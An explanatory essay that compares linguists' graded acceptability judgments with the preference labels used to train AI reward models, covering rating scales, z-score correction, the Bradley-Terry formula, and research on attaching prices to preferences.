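# Graded acceptability ratings and the calibration of preference labels for AI output

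## Acceptability judgments and preference labels

Linguists study the grammar of a language partly by asking its speakers how sentences sound. Here are three sentences of English:

- The striker must have deliberately fouled the goalkeeper.
- The striker must have fouled deliberately the goalkeeper.
- Student must read much book for they become clever.

The first sentence is fine. The second is off, but not nearly as far off as the third, which is bad even though nobody has trouble understanding it. Linguists call such reactions acceptability judgments, and a judgment that allows degrees between good and bad is called graded (or "gradient").

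Companies that build AI systems collect similar judgments. They show a person two answers from a language model and ask which is better, and sometimes by how much. Each recorded reply is called a preference label, and the companies train further models on these labels. Linguists have spent decades finding out how graded judgments go wrong and how to correct them, and the developers' problem looks similar enough that some of their methods might work for preference labels too.

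### The marks

In a linguistics article, the author usually reports a judgment by putting a mark in front of the sentence. Żychliński (2021), in *A critical look at partial acceptability in English and Polish*, illustrates the conventional scale with examples from published papers:

| Mark | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| none | acceptable | John and Bill sang and danced, respectively. |
| ? | slightly degraded | John isn't inviting anyone without saying who he isn't inviting. |
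| ?? | degraded | Each occasional beer is good for you. |
| ?\* | severely degraded | To what extent is that the moon is made of cheese a theory worth considering. |
| \* | unacceptable | I saw two man without identifying themselves. |

Two other marks fall outside this scale. A hash (#) marks a sentence that is well formed but makes no sense or does not fit its context, such as "My toothbrush is pregnant again", and a percent sign (%) marks one that some speakers accept and others reject. The asterisk, the oldest of all these marks, began in historical linguistics as the sign for an unattested form. *The asterisk from historical to descriptive and theoretical linguistics* traces how it came to mean an impossible form, and then an ungrammatical sentence.

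Linguists use the scale loosely. Żychliński counted 4,491 judgments in 40 articles on English from 2010 to 2018. Only 316 of them, or 7%, were marked with something other than a plain pass or an asterisk. Nearly a third of those were hashes, so sentences with question marks make up less than 5% of the total. Authors mostly treated a single question mark as a pass and a double one as a fail, so they were largely using a graded notation for yes-or-no judgments. They also disagreed about what a mark means. One sentence had ?? in its original source and ? in a later article, whose author called it close to perfect.

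The sentence about the striker shows the same looseness. *What are these */?/*?/??/# symbols?* (2009), a page of notes for a linguistics course, uses an unqualified asterisk to mark "Pat ate quickly the apple" as bad. The adverb stands between verb and object there, as it does in "fouled deliberately the goalkeeper". But Gerbrich, Schreier and Featherston (2019), in *Standard items for English judgment studies*, used experiments to sort constructions into five levels of acceptability, and *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction*, a study of how repeated exposure affects ratings, uses the striker sentence as an example of the middle level. The student sentence is on the lowest level.

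### Acceptability and grammaticality

Linguists often call these reactions grammaticality judgments, but Schütze and Sprouse explain in *Judgment Data* why the name is misleading. They use "grammar" to mean a structure in the speaker's mind. Speakers cannot inspect this structure, so they cannot have an impression of whether a sentence conforms to it. They can only report acceptability, which is how good or bad the sentence sounds to them. Schütze and Sprouse class acceptability with perceptions such as loudness and pain, which researchers also have to study through people's reports because they cannot measure them directly.

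*The deep difference between acceptable and grammatical* (2016), a post on the blog Faculty of Language, describes how speakers place sentences on a scale of acceptability and linguists then use grammaticality to explain, at least in part, where the sentences fall.

The two can come apart in either direction. *The Syntactic Acceptability Dataset (Preview)* (2025) quotes a famous case from the 1960s, "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt." It breaks no rule of English: the dog chased the cat, the cat killed the rat, and the rat ate the malt. Hardly anyone can take it in at one reading, and linguists usually blame the limits of memory rather than the grammar. Now delete "killed". The cat has lost its verb and the sentence is ungrammatical, yet linguists have reported since the 1980s that cuts of this kind make such sentences sound better. Anyone who read grammaticality straight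 off acceptability would get both versions wrong. (Linguists also dispute whether grammar itself comes in degrees; Sprouse (2007), in *Continuous Acceptability, Categorical Grammaticality, and Experimental Syntax*, defends the view that it does not.)

### From the armchair to the experiment

An informant is a speaker who judges sentences for a linguist, and for a long time linguists usually acted as their own informants. Schütze and Sprouse list how this practice differs from the norm in psychology: it uses fewer than ten speakers, most of them linguists, with two or three possible answers, few examples of each construction and little systematic analysis. A linguist who knows which judgment would support the theory may be biased toward that judgment. Defenders reply that training makes linguists better at judging sentences, as it makes wine tasters better at judging wine.

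The habit did little damage, according to the largest test that Schütze and Sprouse describe. Jon Sprouse and Diogo Almeida tested 469 data points from an introductory syntax textbook on 440 people with no training in linguistics, and at most 2% failed to replicate. But textbook examples are probably the safest in the field, and Schütze and Sprouse leave the question open for examples in current journal articles. Juzek compared experts' ratings with experimental ones and found good agreement overall but many exceptions, and recommends adding quantitative methods whenever a theory depends on the data.

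Small effects are another reason to ask more people. When experimenters tested the missing-verb effect with a rating scale, they found no difference between the full sentences and the shortened ones. A later analysis suggested that they had asked too few people, since a numerical rating task needs at least 78 informants to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect.

*Sentence Acceptability Experiments* (Goodall, 2021) summarises the fairly standard form of the experiments that replaced linguists' informal judgments. Schütze and Sprouse give an example of the reasoning. Suppose that "Which book did you make the claim that John bought?" sounds better than "What did you make the claim that John bought?" "Which book" might repair something peculiar to this construction, or it might improve any question. The experimenter therefore adds a second pair in which the verb "claim" replaces the problematic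 noun ("What did you claim that John bought?" and "Which book did you claim that John bought?") and checks whether the difference in acceptability is larger in the first pair than in the second. Each of the four sentence types needs several wordings, ideally eight or more, so that no single noun or verb drives the result, and no informant sees the same wording in two versions. The experimenter also mixes in unrelated sentences, called fillers, which hide the purpose of the study and, if well chosen, get informants to use the whole scale.

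### How a preference label becomes a reward

AI developers gather preference labels in a simpler way. They have a language model write two answers to a prompt, which is a question or instruction, and a rater picks the better one using written guidelines. On some forms, the rater also marks the strength of the preference, with options such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". The prompt, the answers and the choice then go into a dataset.

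Choosing the better of two AI answers is a forced-choice task, like those in which linguists show an informant two sentences and ask which is more acceptable, but the instructions are quite different. Informants are told to ignore whether a sentence is true, plausible or likely to come up, and whether it obeys the rules taught at school. A rater of AI output usually has to weigh truth, usefulness, safety and tone together and give one verdict. That verdict is still only a report of how the two answers struck the rater. A developer who wants to know which answer is more accurate has to infer it, much as a linguist infers grammaticality from acceptability judgments.

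People cannot judge every answer that a model gives during training, so developers build a stand-in for them. A reward model is typically a language model with a changed output layer: it takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score r. No rater ever supplies such a number. The developer instead assumes that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between two hidden scores, an idea known as the Bradley-Terry model after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

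P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible under the formula. Each label pushes the chosen output's score up and the other's down, and the push is stronger when the model gave the recorded choice a lower probability.

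The chance depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding ten to both scores leaves it at 73%, so a score of 4 means nothing on its own. This does no harm when the developer uses the reward model to pick the best of several drafts for one prompt. More often, the developer uses the scores for reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and updates make the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some methods leave out the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the labels, using the same formula. In all these cases, a habit that many raters share, such as favoring long answers, can end up in the finished system.

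### Scales, scores and calibration

The order in which runners finish a race is ordinal data because it gives only their ranking. Their times are cardinal data because the gaps between them also have meaningful sizes. A single preference label is ordinal. Ratings from 1 to 7 look cardinal, but Schütze and Sprouse warn that an informant may not treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" have the same weakness, since they indicate which preference is stronger but not by how much. Reward scores are cardinal, but only because the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one response is preferred to the other.

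Raters also differ in scale use. Some rate severely, and others avoid the ends of the scale. Linguists commonly correct for this with the z-score, which is a rating minus the rater's own mean, divided by the rater's own standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely numbers spread around their mean). Suppose one informant rates three sentences 3, 4 and 5, and another rates the same three 1, 4 and 7. Both have a mean of 4, but their standard deviations are 1 and 3. After the correction, both sets of ratings become −1, 0 and 1, so the two informants agree.

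Schütze and Sprouse recommend the z-score correction as routine for numerical ratings. It works best when everyone has judged comparable material. If one informant happened to get worse sentences than another, the correction would remove a real difference between the sentences as if it were a difference in the informants' severity. Because it only shifts and stretches each person's ratings, it also doesn't fix uneven steps in the scale. It can't be applied to bare choices between A and B, because the raters give no numbers.

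Test-retest reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same items agree. A researcher can check it for one rater, by showing the rater the same items again a week later, or for the average of a group. High reliability does not make a judgment right, since a rater who always picks the longer answer will be perfectly reliable.

"Calibration" has two senses that are easy to confuse here because both apply to the same data. Scale calibration means tying ratings to known reference points, so that a number means the same thing from any rater. Featherston argues in *A standard scale of well-formedness* that linguistics needs its own equivalents of the boiling and freezing points used to calibrate thermometers. Probability calibration is the match between predicted chances and observed frequencies. With a calibrated reward model, raters choose response A in about 73% of the pairs for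 which the model's scores imply a 73% chance of that choice. A developer can have either kind of calibration without the other. A reward model may predict its raters' pooled choices very well even if each rater means something different by "significantly better", and it may be overconfident even if its raters share a scale perfectly.

### Three versions of the question

A reference item is an item of known level that everyone rates and that fixes a point on the scale. If the linguists' sentences were used as reference items for AI output, the striker sentence would mark the middle of a scale on which raters also place, say, two explanations of a tax rule. This makes sense only if clumsy word order and a muddled explanation are bad in the same way, or at least in ways that a rater can compare.

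Ratings of the sentences might show how a rater uses rating scales. If a rater gives the striker sentence 2 out of 7 where most people give it 4, a developer might conclude that the rater is severe and adjust that person's ratings of AI answers upwards. This would require the rater's severity to be a stable habit that shows up in both tasks, but would not require the sentences and answers to share a scale.

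Developers could adapt the procedure Gerbrich and colleagues used for English constructions to AI answers. They would collect many ratings of candidate answers, keep the answers whose ratings stay at a steady level, and mix those into every rater's work. Such answers may be hard to find, because people may disagree more about what makes a good explanation of a tax rule than about where adverbs go in an English sentence.

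## What a choice between two items leaves out

The simplest label records only which of two items is better. Raters can give it quickly, and it has no scale for severe and lenient raters to use differently. A developer should therefore first ask whether plain choices are enough, as they are for much of what linguists do.

### How well contrasts hold up

The textbook study by Sprouse and Almeida left open whether examples from journals would hold up as well. Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013) tested this in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments*, using a random sample from *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading journal of grammatical theory. They drew 150 English sentences that linguists had marked as degraded between 2001 and 2010, and paired each with a closely matched sentence that was supposed to be better. They wrote eight versions of every pair and recruited 936 people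 online, 312 for each of three tasks. One group rated sentences from 1 to 7, another rated them relative to a reference sentence, and the third picked the more acceptable sentence of each pair.

One pair was a duplicate, which left 149. In the choice task, people significantly preferred the same sentence as the linguist in 95% of the pairs, with a margin of error of five to six points. Other combinations of task and statistical test gave figures between 85% and 99%, and the choice task was generally the best at detecting a difference.

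In all three tasks, the results for two pairs were the reverse of the linguists' judgments. In one of these pairs, a linguist had put an asterisk on "There is likely a man to appear" and left "There is likely to appear a man" unmarked, but the participants preferred the sentence with the asterisk. Sprouse and colleagues don't conclude that the linguist was wrong, since untrained readers may misread a sentence in ways that a linguist would not.

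In a choice task, the share of people who pick each sentence is only a rough guide to how much the two differ in acceptability. The task also gives no comparison between sentences that nobody saw side by side.

Juzek and Häussler (2020), in *Data convergence in syntactic theory and the role of sentence pairs*, object that theories of grammar need those comparisons. Consider three questions that they take from the literature:

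- Which topic do you think that I talked about?
- Which topic did John ask who was talking about?
- Which topic did you leave because Mary talked about?

The first question is fine. In the other two, "which topic" belongs to a part of the sentence that question words can't easily leave, which linguists call an island. Linguists expect the third question to be worse than the second, so the theory has to rank all three, not just separate good from bad. Other arguments depend on the size of the differences, such as whether two faults in one sentence lower its acceptability by more than the sum of their separate penalties. Choices between two items can establish that each faulty sentence is worse than the faultless one, but not by how much, so the penalties can't be added.

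Juzek and Häussler tested linguists' marks on sentences shown without their paired counterparts. They took 50 asterisked and 50 unmarked sentences from the same ten years of the journal and had 111 people rate them from 1 to 7. The marks and ratings agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.457, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Twenty sentences had average ratings on the wrong side of the midpoint, or 15 after a z-score correction. "I read something yesterday John had recommended" averaged 6.08 despite its asterisk, and "John is much taller than Mary than Bill is" averaged 2.50 without one.

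Comparing sentences in pairs can miss this kind of error. The linguist who put the asterisk on the first of those sentences accepts the version with "that" before "John". If that version had averaged 6.3, the expected contrast would still have appeared, even though readers find the supposedly bad sentence nearly perfect.

The two studies are closer than they appear from the figures of 95% and 0.457, and Juzek and Häussler say their result doesn't contradict the earlier one. Sprouse and colleagues also sorted 285 of their sentences individually, and just under 10% fell on the wrong side of the line. But they placed the line wherever it produced the fewest errors, while Juzek and Häussler fixed it at the middle of the scale. Juzek and Häussler also tested only one wording of each sentence, so odd wording could lower a rating. Still, choices between two sentences work very well for detecting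 contrasts but give much less information about how sentences from different pairs compare.

### One medical fix against two style gains

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make a parallel argument about preference labels. Suppose a developer compares two models on three prompts. On a medical question, model A avoids a dangerous error that model B makes, an improvement worth 100. On the other two prompts, model B writes with slightly better style, worth 0.2 each time. Raters who only choose the better answer give B two wins and A one, even though A's advantage is worth 100 and B's advantages total 0.4.

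The developer faces this problem because training adjusts one model for all prompts at once, and a change that helps with some prompts can hurt with others. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test items while they trained a model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The average error fell, but on 27% of the items the error was higher than at the start. The labels contained no information about which of these trade-offs were worth making.

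They prove that no algorithm can always find the model the developer most prefers if it receives only choices between answers to the same prompt, no matter how many. "Always" means for every possible preference and every set of models the developer could end up with.

Suppose two models differ on only two prompts, and each gives the better answer to one of them. Two developers agree on which answers are better but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they want different models. Because their preference labels are identical, any algorithm must give both developers the same model, so one of them gets the wrong model.

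This problem is different from disagreement among raters, since each developer in the proof has a single, consistent preference. The theorem is also a worst-case result. A developer who already knows that medical prompts matter more can give them extra weight by hand. This is consistent with the theorem, because the weights supply the information missing from the choices.

How much can the missing information cost? Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove a stronger result. They treat a language model as a stock of strategies for answering, which later training can only assign to queries. Since the model can't tell all queries apart, it has to use one strategy for many of them. Here is a case with three queries and three strategies, with numbers that fit the conditions of their example:

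| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

C is the best strategy overall, but it doesn't come first on any query. Earlier work showed that the standard way of training on preference labels amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that here gives two points for each first place and one for each second. A gets four points, C gets three and B gets two, so training settles on A. Zhao and colleagues think this hurts careful reasoning in particular. A model that repeatedly checks its work may rarely fail, even though it may also rarely give the most elegant answer.

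They also prove that for any starting model and training method, there is some goal on which training from choices alone gives a poor result, even with unlimited choices and no mistakes by raters. The best available model beats the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

These statements also describe the worst case, and ordinary training may do much better. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), an overview of what voting theory implies for AI training, notes that comparisons can't exactly identify the answer raters value most on average, but that a model trained on them may still come close. However, that result concerns different people's preferences about one prompt, while the medical example is about weighing one prompt against another.

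### Reading strength from how often raters agree

Developers use the Bradley-Terry formula to convert choices into cardinal scores. If 73% of raters prefer the better answer in one pair and 98% prefer it in another, the score gap is about four times as large in the second pair. Many choices together may therefore show how strong a preference is, which a single choice does not.

Whitfill and Slocum reply with two pairs of answers. In the first, the answers are identical except for an obvious spelling error in one. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly every rater will pick the better answer both times. If 99 out of 100 do so in each pair, the formula assigns both pairs the same gap of 4.6 points, so the medical error counts for no more than the typo.

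In the earlier example, a gap of 0.2 in Bradley-Terry scores means that only 55% of raters choose the better answer. But if the answers differ only by an obvious spelling mistake, almost all raters would choose the one without it, however little the mistake matters.

This happens because of the assumptions behind the formula, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Each answer has a true score, each rater perceives it with some personal bias, and the rater picks whichever answer then looks better. The formula follows if these biases vary by the same amount for every pair. In effect, it measures the gap between two answers in units of rater disagreement. A typo barely changes the value of an answer, but people hardly disagree about typos, so the gap looks very large.

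In practice, developers also usually have each pair compared only once, as Sun and colleagues and Whitfill and Slocum both point out, and a single choice can't show how often one item would be chosen over the other. A reward model has to estimate that frequency from similar pairs. Better estimates would not fix the underlying problem, because Zhao and colleagues find that their impossibility result still holds when choices are noisy in the manner of a Bradley-Terry model.

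Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. That is enough when a developer wants the best of ten drafts for one prompt, because any stretching of the scores that preserves their order leaves the same draft on top. Choices between two items may also be the better way to produce a ranking. According to *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025), ratings in fixed steps are less efficient than comparisons for ranking items, even without any noise, if the researcher doesn't know where each rater draws the line between one grade and the next. Grades become necessary when a developer has to weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another.

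Choices between answers to *different* prompts may supply some of the missing information. Sun and colleagues see no inherent reason to compare only answers to the same prompt, and recommend mixing prompts. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) adds the condition that there must be one underlying score that is comparable between prompts. Even then, these choices rank the answers, which only sometimes shows which improvement is larger. If raters place the good answer to a medical prompt above both answers to a style prompt, and the dangerous medical answer below both, the medical improvement must be larger. If the two ranges only partly overlap, the order of the four answers doesn't settle which improvement is larger. Asking raters which of the two improvements they would rather have is more direct, but they have to read four answers to produce one label.

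### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum borrow their solution from economics. A rater picks the better of two answers and then states a willingness to pay, the most they would spend to get that answer instead of the other.

Unlike grades, dollar amounts have a fixed ratio to one another, so five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar whatever the prompt is about. This assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to the rater, which seems fair for small sums. If the prices are accurate and cover every pair, a model trained to maximize total value will be the one the developer most prefers, so the theorem does not apply to prices.

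The researchers collected prices for more than 25,000 pairs of answers from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different models. The five raters were a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with labeling experience. The researchers reported that naming a price made each item take 6 to 10% longer, which is a small increase for the extra information.

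Some of the rated differences between answers look sensible. In a randomly chosen pair with a large difference, the rater scored a full answer about data structures 6.34 higher than a response that was only a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a small difference, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" acceptably, and the rater scored the more formal and informative one only 0.13 higher.

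But no money changed hands, and people may name prices that they wouldn't pay. In the meta-analysis that Whitfill and Slocum cite to defend the shortcut, the typical stated value was about 1.35 times the real one, though a few studies found far larger gaps. If raters exaggerated every price by the same factor, the trade-offs would stay the same, but uneven exaggeration would distort them. For example, raters might name a high price for a safety fix because that seems responsible, while no similar pressure would raise their prices for style.

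Only one rater labeled each pair used in training, whereas Sprouse and colleagues had 104 people judge each sentence type in each task. On a small separate set, the raters agreed with each other about 67% of the time.

Whitfill and Slocum offer two further arguments for the quality of the prices, and neither is strong. They trained one model on the choices with DPO and another on the prices with an adapted version of DPO, and found that the second predicted unseen prices with 56% less squared error. This is evidence only that the prices weren't pure noise, because the second model had trained on prices from the same five raters and the first had trained on no prices at all. If the raters had put higher prices on longer answers regardless of quality, the second model would have learned that pattern and outperformed the first just as easily.

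They also observe that the prices cluster more tightly than a logistic curve, the bell-like curve behind the Bradley-Terry formula, and take this as evidence against the formula. But in Sun and colleagues' derivation, the logistic curve describes how raters' biases vary around the true gap for a given pair. It doesn't restrict how the true gaps vary between pairs, and a chart of 25,000 different pairs mostly shows that variation.

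### What the prices change in training

The most convincing evidence comes from a small experiment in which Whitfill and Slocum constructed pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a rater to say which model was better overall. The same raters also chose between the two answers to each prompt and put a price on the difference. The method trained on prices picked the model that the rater preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for the method trained on choices.

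The two methods picked different models in only 48 of those cases, so counting wins was good enough in nearly nine cases out of ten. Where they differed, the prices led to a model the rater preferred 44 times, and counting wins did so 16 times. These add up to more than 48 because either model counted as correct when the rater had no preference. However, Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded one that looked promising, which tends to make a result look stronger than it is.

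One simulation used an existing reward model as the source of true values and trained a small language model on answers it had scored. Training on the exact differences in score gave 50% more average reward than training on the choices alone. This figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because the simulated rater never misjudged a difference and real raters often will.

With the human prices, the gains were smaller and less even:

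| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the answer that the rater preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, judged how important each difference was and whether it was one of substance or style. The Arena-Hard benchmark counts how often a model's answers beat those of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model.

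The pattern matches the theory's prediction. Training on prices hardly changes how often the model agrees with the rater, but it shifts that agreement toward the pairs that matter more. The model does worse on style as a result, a loss that a developer who believes the prices has reason to accept. The individual numbers deserve less trust, because Whitfill and Slocum report no significance tests for this part, and the two style figures would fit a set of just nine pairs, with six right in one case and five in the other. The improvement on Arena-Hard is more than half in relative terms, but both models lose to GPT-4 well over 90% of the time.

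The results also depend heavily on how tightly training holds the model to its starting point. When the constraint was looser, the model trained on prices favored the rater's choice 65% of the time, and the other model did so 50% of the time. When it was tighter, both did so only 34% of the time, which is worse than guessing. On three standard tests of knowledge, truthfulness and reasoning, the two models differed by less than half a point. The argument began with a dangerous medical error, but these experiments don't yet show that training on prices makes a model's answers more accurate.

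### Grades need a unit that all prompts share

Asking raters how much better an answer is may not solve the problem. If a developer uses a seven-point scale of preference strength in place of money, a rater might give the medical fix a 7 and each of the two style gains a 4. That order is sensible, but the style gains add up to 8 and model B wins again, because the medical fix deserves more than a 7 and the scale goes no higher.

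The same thing can happen without a ceiling if raters grade each difference by the standards of its own prompt. "Significantly better" may mean something different for a birthday poem than for advice about a drug. The theorem's proof then works as before, because two developers can agree on every grade and still disagree about which prompt matters more.

Whitfill and Slocum show that two sets of scores express the same preference between models if one can be turned into the other by multiplying every score by the same positive number and then adding a number to all the scores for each prompt. The added number can differ from prompt to prompt, because every model answers every prompt and so gains the same amount. Raters can therefore score every answer about tax law two points too low without affecting the comparison between models, but the comparison can change if a point is worth more on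 tax questions than on poems.

The linguists' z-score doesn't fix this. It can make ratings from a severe and a lenient rater comparable, and Whitfill and Slocum do something similar when they divide each rater's prices by that rater's standard deviation. But the z-score applies one correction to all of a person's ratings, so if the person's unit changes from prompt to prompt, it still changes after the correction.

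They came closer to a solution with some of the pairs, for which they set the value of a reference improvement at 1 and asked raters to value other improvements relative to it. This improvement serves as a reference item in the linguists' sense, except that it fixes the size of a difference rather than a level of quality. They pooled these values with the dollar prices to get a larger dataset and did not report whether the two kinds of values agreed.

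## What a middling rating can mean

Grades are more useful than plain choices only if a middling grade means a middling item, and often it doesn't. Suppose a group rates three sentences from 1 to 7, and each averages 4.

Everyone gives the first sentence a 4. It might be the one about the striker, which is off but not terrible.

Half of the group gives the second sentence a 1 and the other half gives it a 7. "The car needs washed" could split raters roughly this way, because it is ordinary English in parts of Scotland and the United States but sounds wrong to most other speakers.

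The third is "The horse raced past the barn fell." It is grammatical (the horse that someone raced past the barn fell), but readers easily misread it. Suppose each person finds the right reading about half the time, and answers 7 when they find it and 1 when they don't.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Standard deviation across raters | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Raters who change their answer when asked again | none | none | half |
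| One rater's average over many rounds | 4 | 1 or 7 | 4 |

The spread of ratings across raters distinguishes the first sentence from the other two. The second and third both get equal numbers of 1s and 7s, so the researcher can't tell them apart from a single round and has to ask the same people again.

Real ratings mix these patterns, so it helps to split the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. For the second and third sentences it is 9. Half the average squared change between a rater's two answers estimates how much of the variance comes from wavering. With the third sentence, half of the raters move by 6 points, so the average squared change is 18 and wavering accounts for all 9. With the second, nobody moves, and the whole 9 comes from lasting differences between people. (This assumes that raters don't simply remember what they said the first time.)

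In *Natural categories*, a well-known experiment on word meanings, McCloskey and Glucksberg asked people questions such as whether an olive is a fruit or whether curtains are furniture. According to an account quoted in *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, people who answered again two weeks later changed 22% of their answers on borderline items and under 3% on clear ones. Carelessness would have affected both kinds of item, so the borderline answers reflect real uncertainty. Disagreement about olives therefore comes partly from people being unsure, not only from fixed differences of opinion.

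Linguists also find groups of informants who judge sentences differently. *Variation in Participants and Stimuli in Acceptability Experiments* (2021) traces some of the variation between informants to small differences between their grammars, and recommends looking at the distribution of ratings and searching for clusters of people who answer alike. This takes a fairly large number of participants, and Häussler and Juzek warn in *Hot Topics Surrounding Acceptability Judgement Tasks* that the typical experiment has too few to tell groups of speakers from random variation.

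A single round of ratings can sometimes rule out a split. Häussler and Juzek list four sentences that linguists had marked with an asterisk and that averaged 3.3 out of 7, among them "Rose saw some taller man than my father." If people had answered only 1 or 7, an average of 3.3 would require about 62% of them to answer 1, and the median would be 1. The actual medians were between 2.5 and 3.5, which means many people must have chosen a rating in between. A 3 from one person may still mean "fairly bad" or "I can't decide."

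### Where the degrees come from

Linguists agree that acceptability comes in degrees, but they disagree about whether grammar does too. Noam Chomsky set out the categorical view in the 1950s, which *Modeling Human Morphological Competence* summarises as the view that a grammar generates all the grammatical sentences of a language and no others. If so, the degrees must come from something other than grammar. *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* lists several candidates, such as the effort of processing a sentence, its probability, and how odd it would be in the situation. The most popular view is probably that acceptability combines error signals from all of these.

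"More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine to many readers until they try to work out what it means. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) attributes the varying strength of this illusion to how readers infer what the writer probably meant. The probabilities of those inferences predict how acceptable the sentence sounds.

A middling rating can also reflect a rater's depleted attention. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes experiments in which people rated sentences after reading a passage. Bad sentences got higher ratings than they did in isolation, and good ones got lower ratings, even when the passage was unrelated to the sentence. The proposed explanation is that reading the passage uses up attention, which moves ratings toward the middle. Raters of AI output often read far more than a short passage,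 so their ratings may shift in the same way.

The response scale also affects ratings. Häussler and Juzek note that a middling sentence may get a higher rating if most of the other sentences in the experiment are terrible.

Other linguists build degrees into the grammar. Frank Keller gives each rule a weight, so that breaking some rules lowers acceptability more than breaking others. Paul Boersma and Bruce Hayes rank the rules and let the ranking shift at random from one occasion to the next. Taken at face value, Keller's theory predicts that one speaker would rate a sentence 4 every time, as with the first sentence above, while a shifting ranking would make the speaker's ratings vary, as with the third. A defender of categorical grammar can also explain varying ratings by supposing that a speaker of several varieties of a language has several competing grammars. Averages over many speakers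 can't show which of these accounts is right.

Häussler and Juzek think that neither side has yet explained the four sentences. Supporters of categorical grammar have to explain what raised the ratings of sentences that are supposed to be ungrammatical, and none of the four is a known illusion like the one about Russia. Supporters of graded grammar need specific rules and weights that predict a rating of about 3.3.

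### Odd numbers and body weight

Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, make a detailed case for the graded side. To get sentences at every level of acceptability without inventing the errors, they took English sentences from the British National Corpus, a large collection of texts, and used Google Translate to turn them into Norwegian, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese and back again. One original sentence, which ends with "their firepower was deadly," had an average rating of 3.69 on a scale from 1 to 4. The version translated through Norwegian had "their firepower fatal" instead and averaged 2.40, and the version translated through Japanese had "firepower they were fatal" and averaged 1.18.

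The raters judged how natural each sentence sounded. Some could only answer "natural" or "unnatural", some had four categories, and some had a slider. All three methods gave nearly the same averages, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94, so any of them would suit a researcher who only needs averages. But this agreement also means that averages can't show whether individuals judge by degrees. If 60% of people say "natural" and 40% say "unnatural", the sentence gets a middling average although nobody gave a middling answer.

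Lau and colleagues therefore looked at individual answers on the slider and found that people often used the middle. But people may use the middle of a slider just because it is there. *What some concepts might not be* (Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, 1983) had shown that people will grade even an all-or-nothing property. Participants rated some odd numbers as better examples of an odd number than others, even though every whole number is either odd or even.

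Armstrong and colleagues proposed that a concept such as "odd number" has two parts. A textbook passage quoted in *odd number in cognitive linguistics of* (2019) describes these as a definition-like core that determines the concept's logic and a separate system that gives priority to typical features. A linguist could similarly argue that grammar is the yes-or-no core of how we judge sentences, and that graded impressions come from something else.

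Lau and colleagues replied with an experiment. They asked people to rate 21 numbers on a slider from "definitely odd" to "definitely even", and then 50 pictures of bodies from thin to fat. Hardly anyone put a number in the middle, while the ratings of bodies were spread along the scale. Ratings of sentences looked much more like the body ratings than the number ratings.

This shows that a slider doesn't produce middling answers by itself. It doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Armstrong and colleagues asked how good an example each number was, while Lau and colleagues asked which kind of number it was. Someone can be certain that 7 is odd and still find it a better example than some long odd number. The slider labels also differed. The sentence slider ran from "extremely unnatural" to "extremely natural", and "extremely" implies degrees in a way that "definitely" does not. That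 wording may explain part of the contrast between numbers and sentences.

Lau and colleagues also tested whether implausible meanings explained the spread in ratings. They asked trained linguists to remove textbook sentences that were odd in meaning or use, which left 133 that were either fine or purely ungrammatical. Ratings of these sentences were still spread along the scale, so odd meanings can't be the main cause. Processing effort could still contribute, and Lau and colleagues accept that graded acceptability doesn't prove that grammar is graded.

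### What sentence probabilities add

Their argument for a graded grammar depends on prediction instead. They trained language models on ordinary text and checked whether the probabilities that the models gave to sentences could predict people's ratings. Raw probabilities are misleading here. "I saw a yak" is much less probable than "I saw a cat" but just as acceptable, and long sentences are generally less probable than short ones. One of their corrections, called SLOR, removes both effects:

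SLOR = (log P(sentence) − log P(words)) / number of words

P(sentence) is the model's probability for the whole sentence. P(words) is what the probability would be if only the frequency of each word mattered.

In *Gradient Probabilistic Models vs Categorical Grammars*, Lappin and Lau report correlations of 0.57 for English and 0.69 for German between corrected probabilities and average ratings. Lau and colleagues argue that no one has yet combined a categorical grammar with a theory of processing precisely enough to predict ratings this well.

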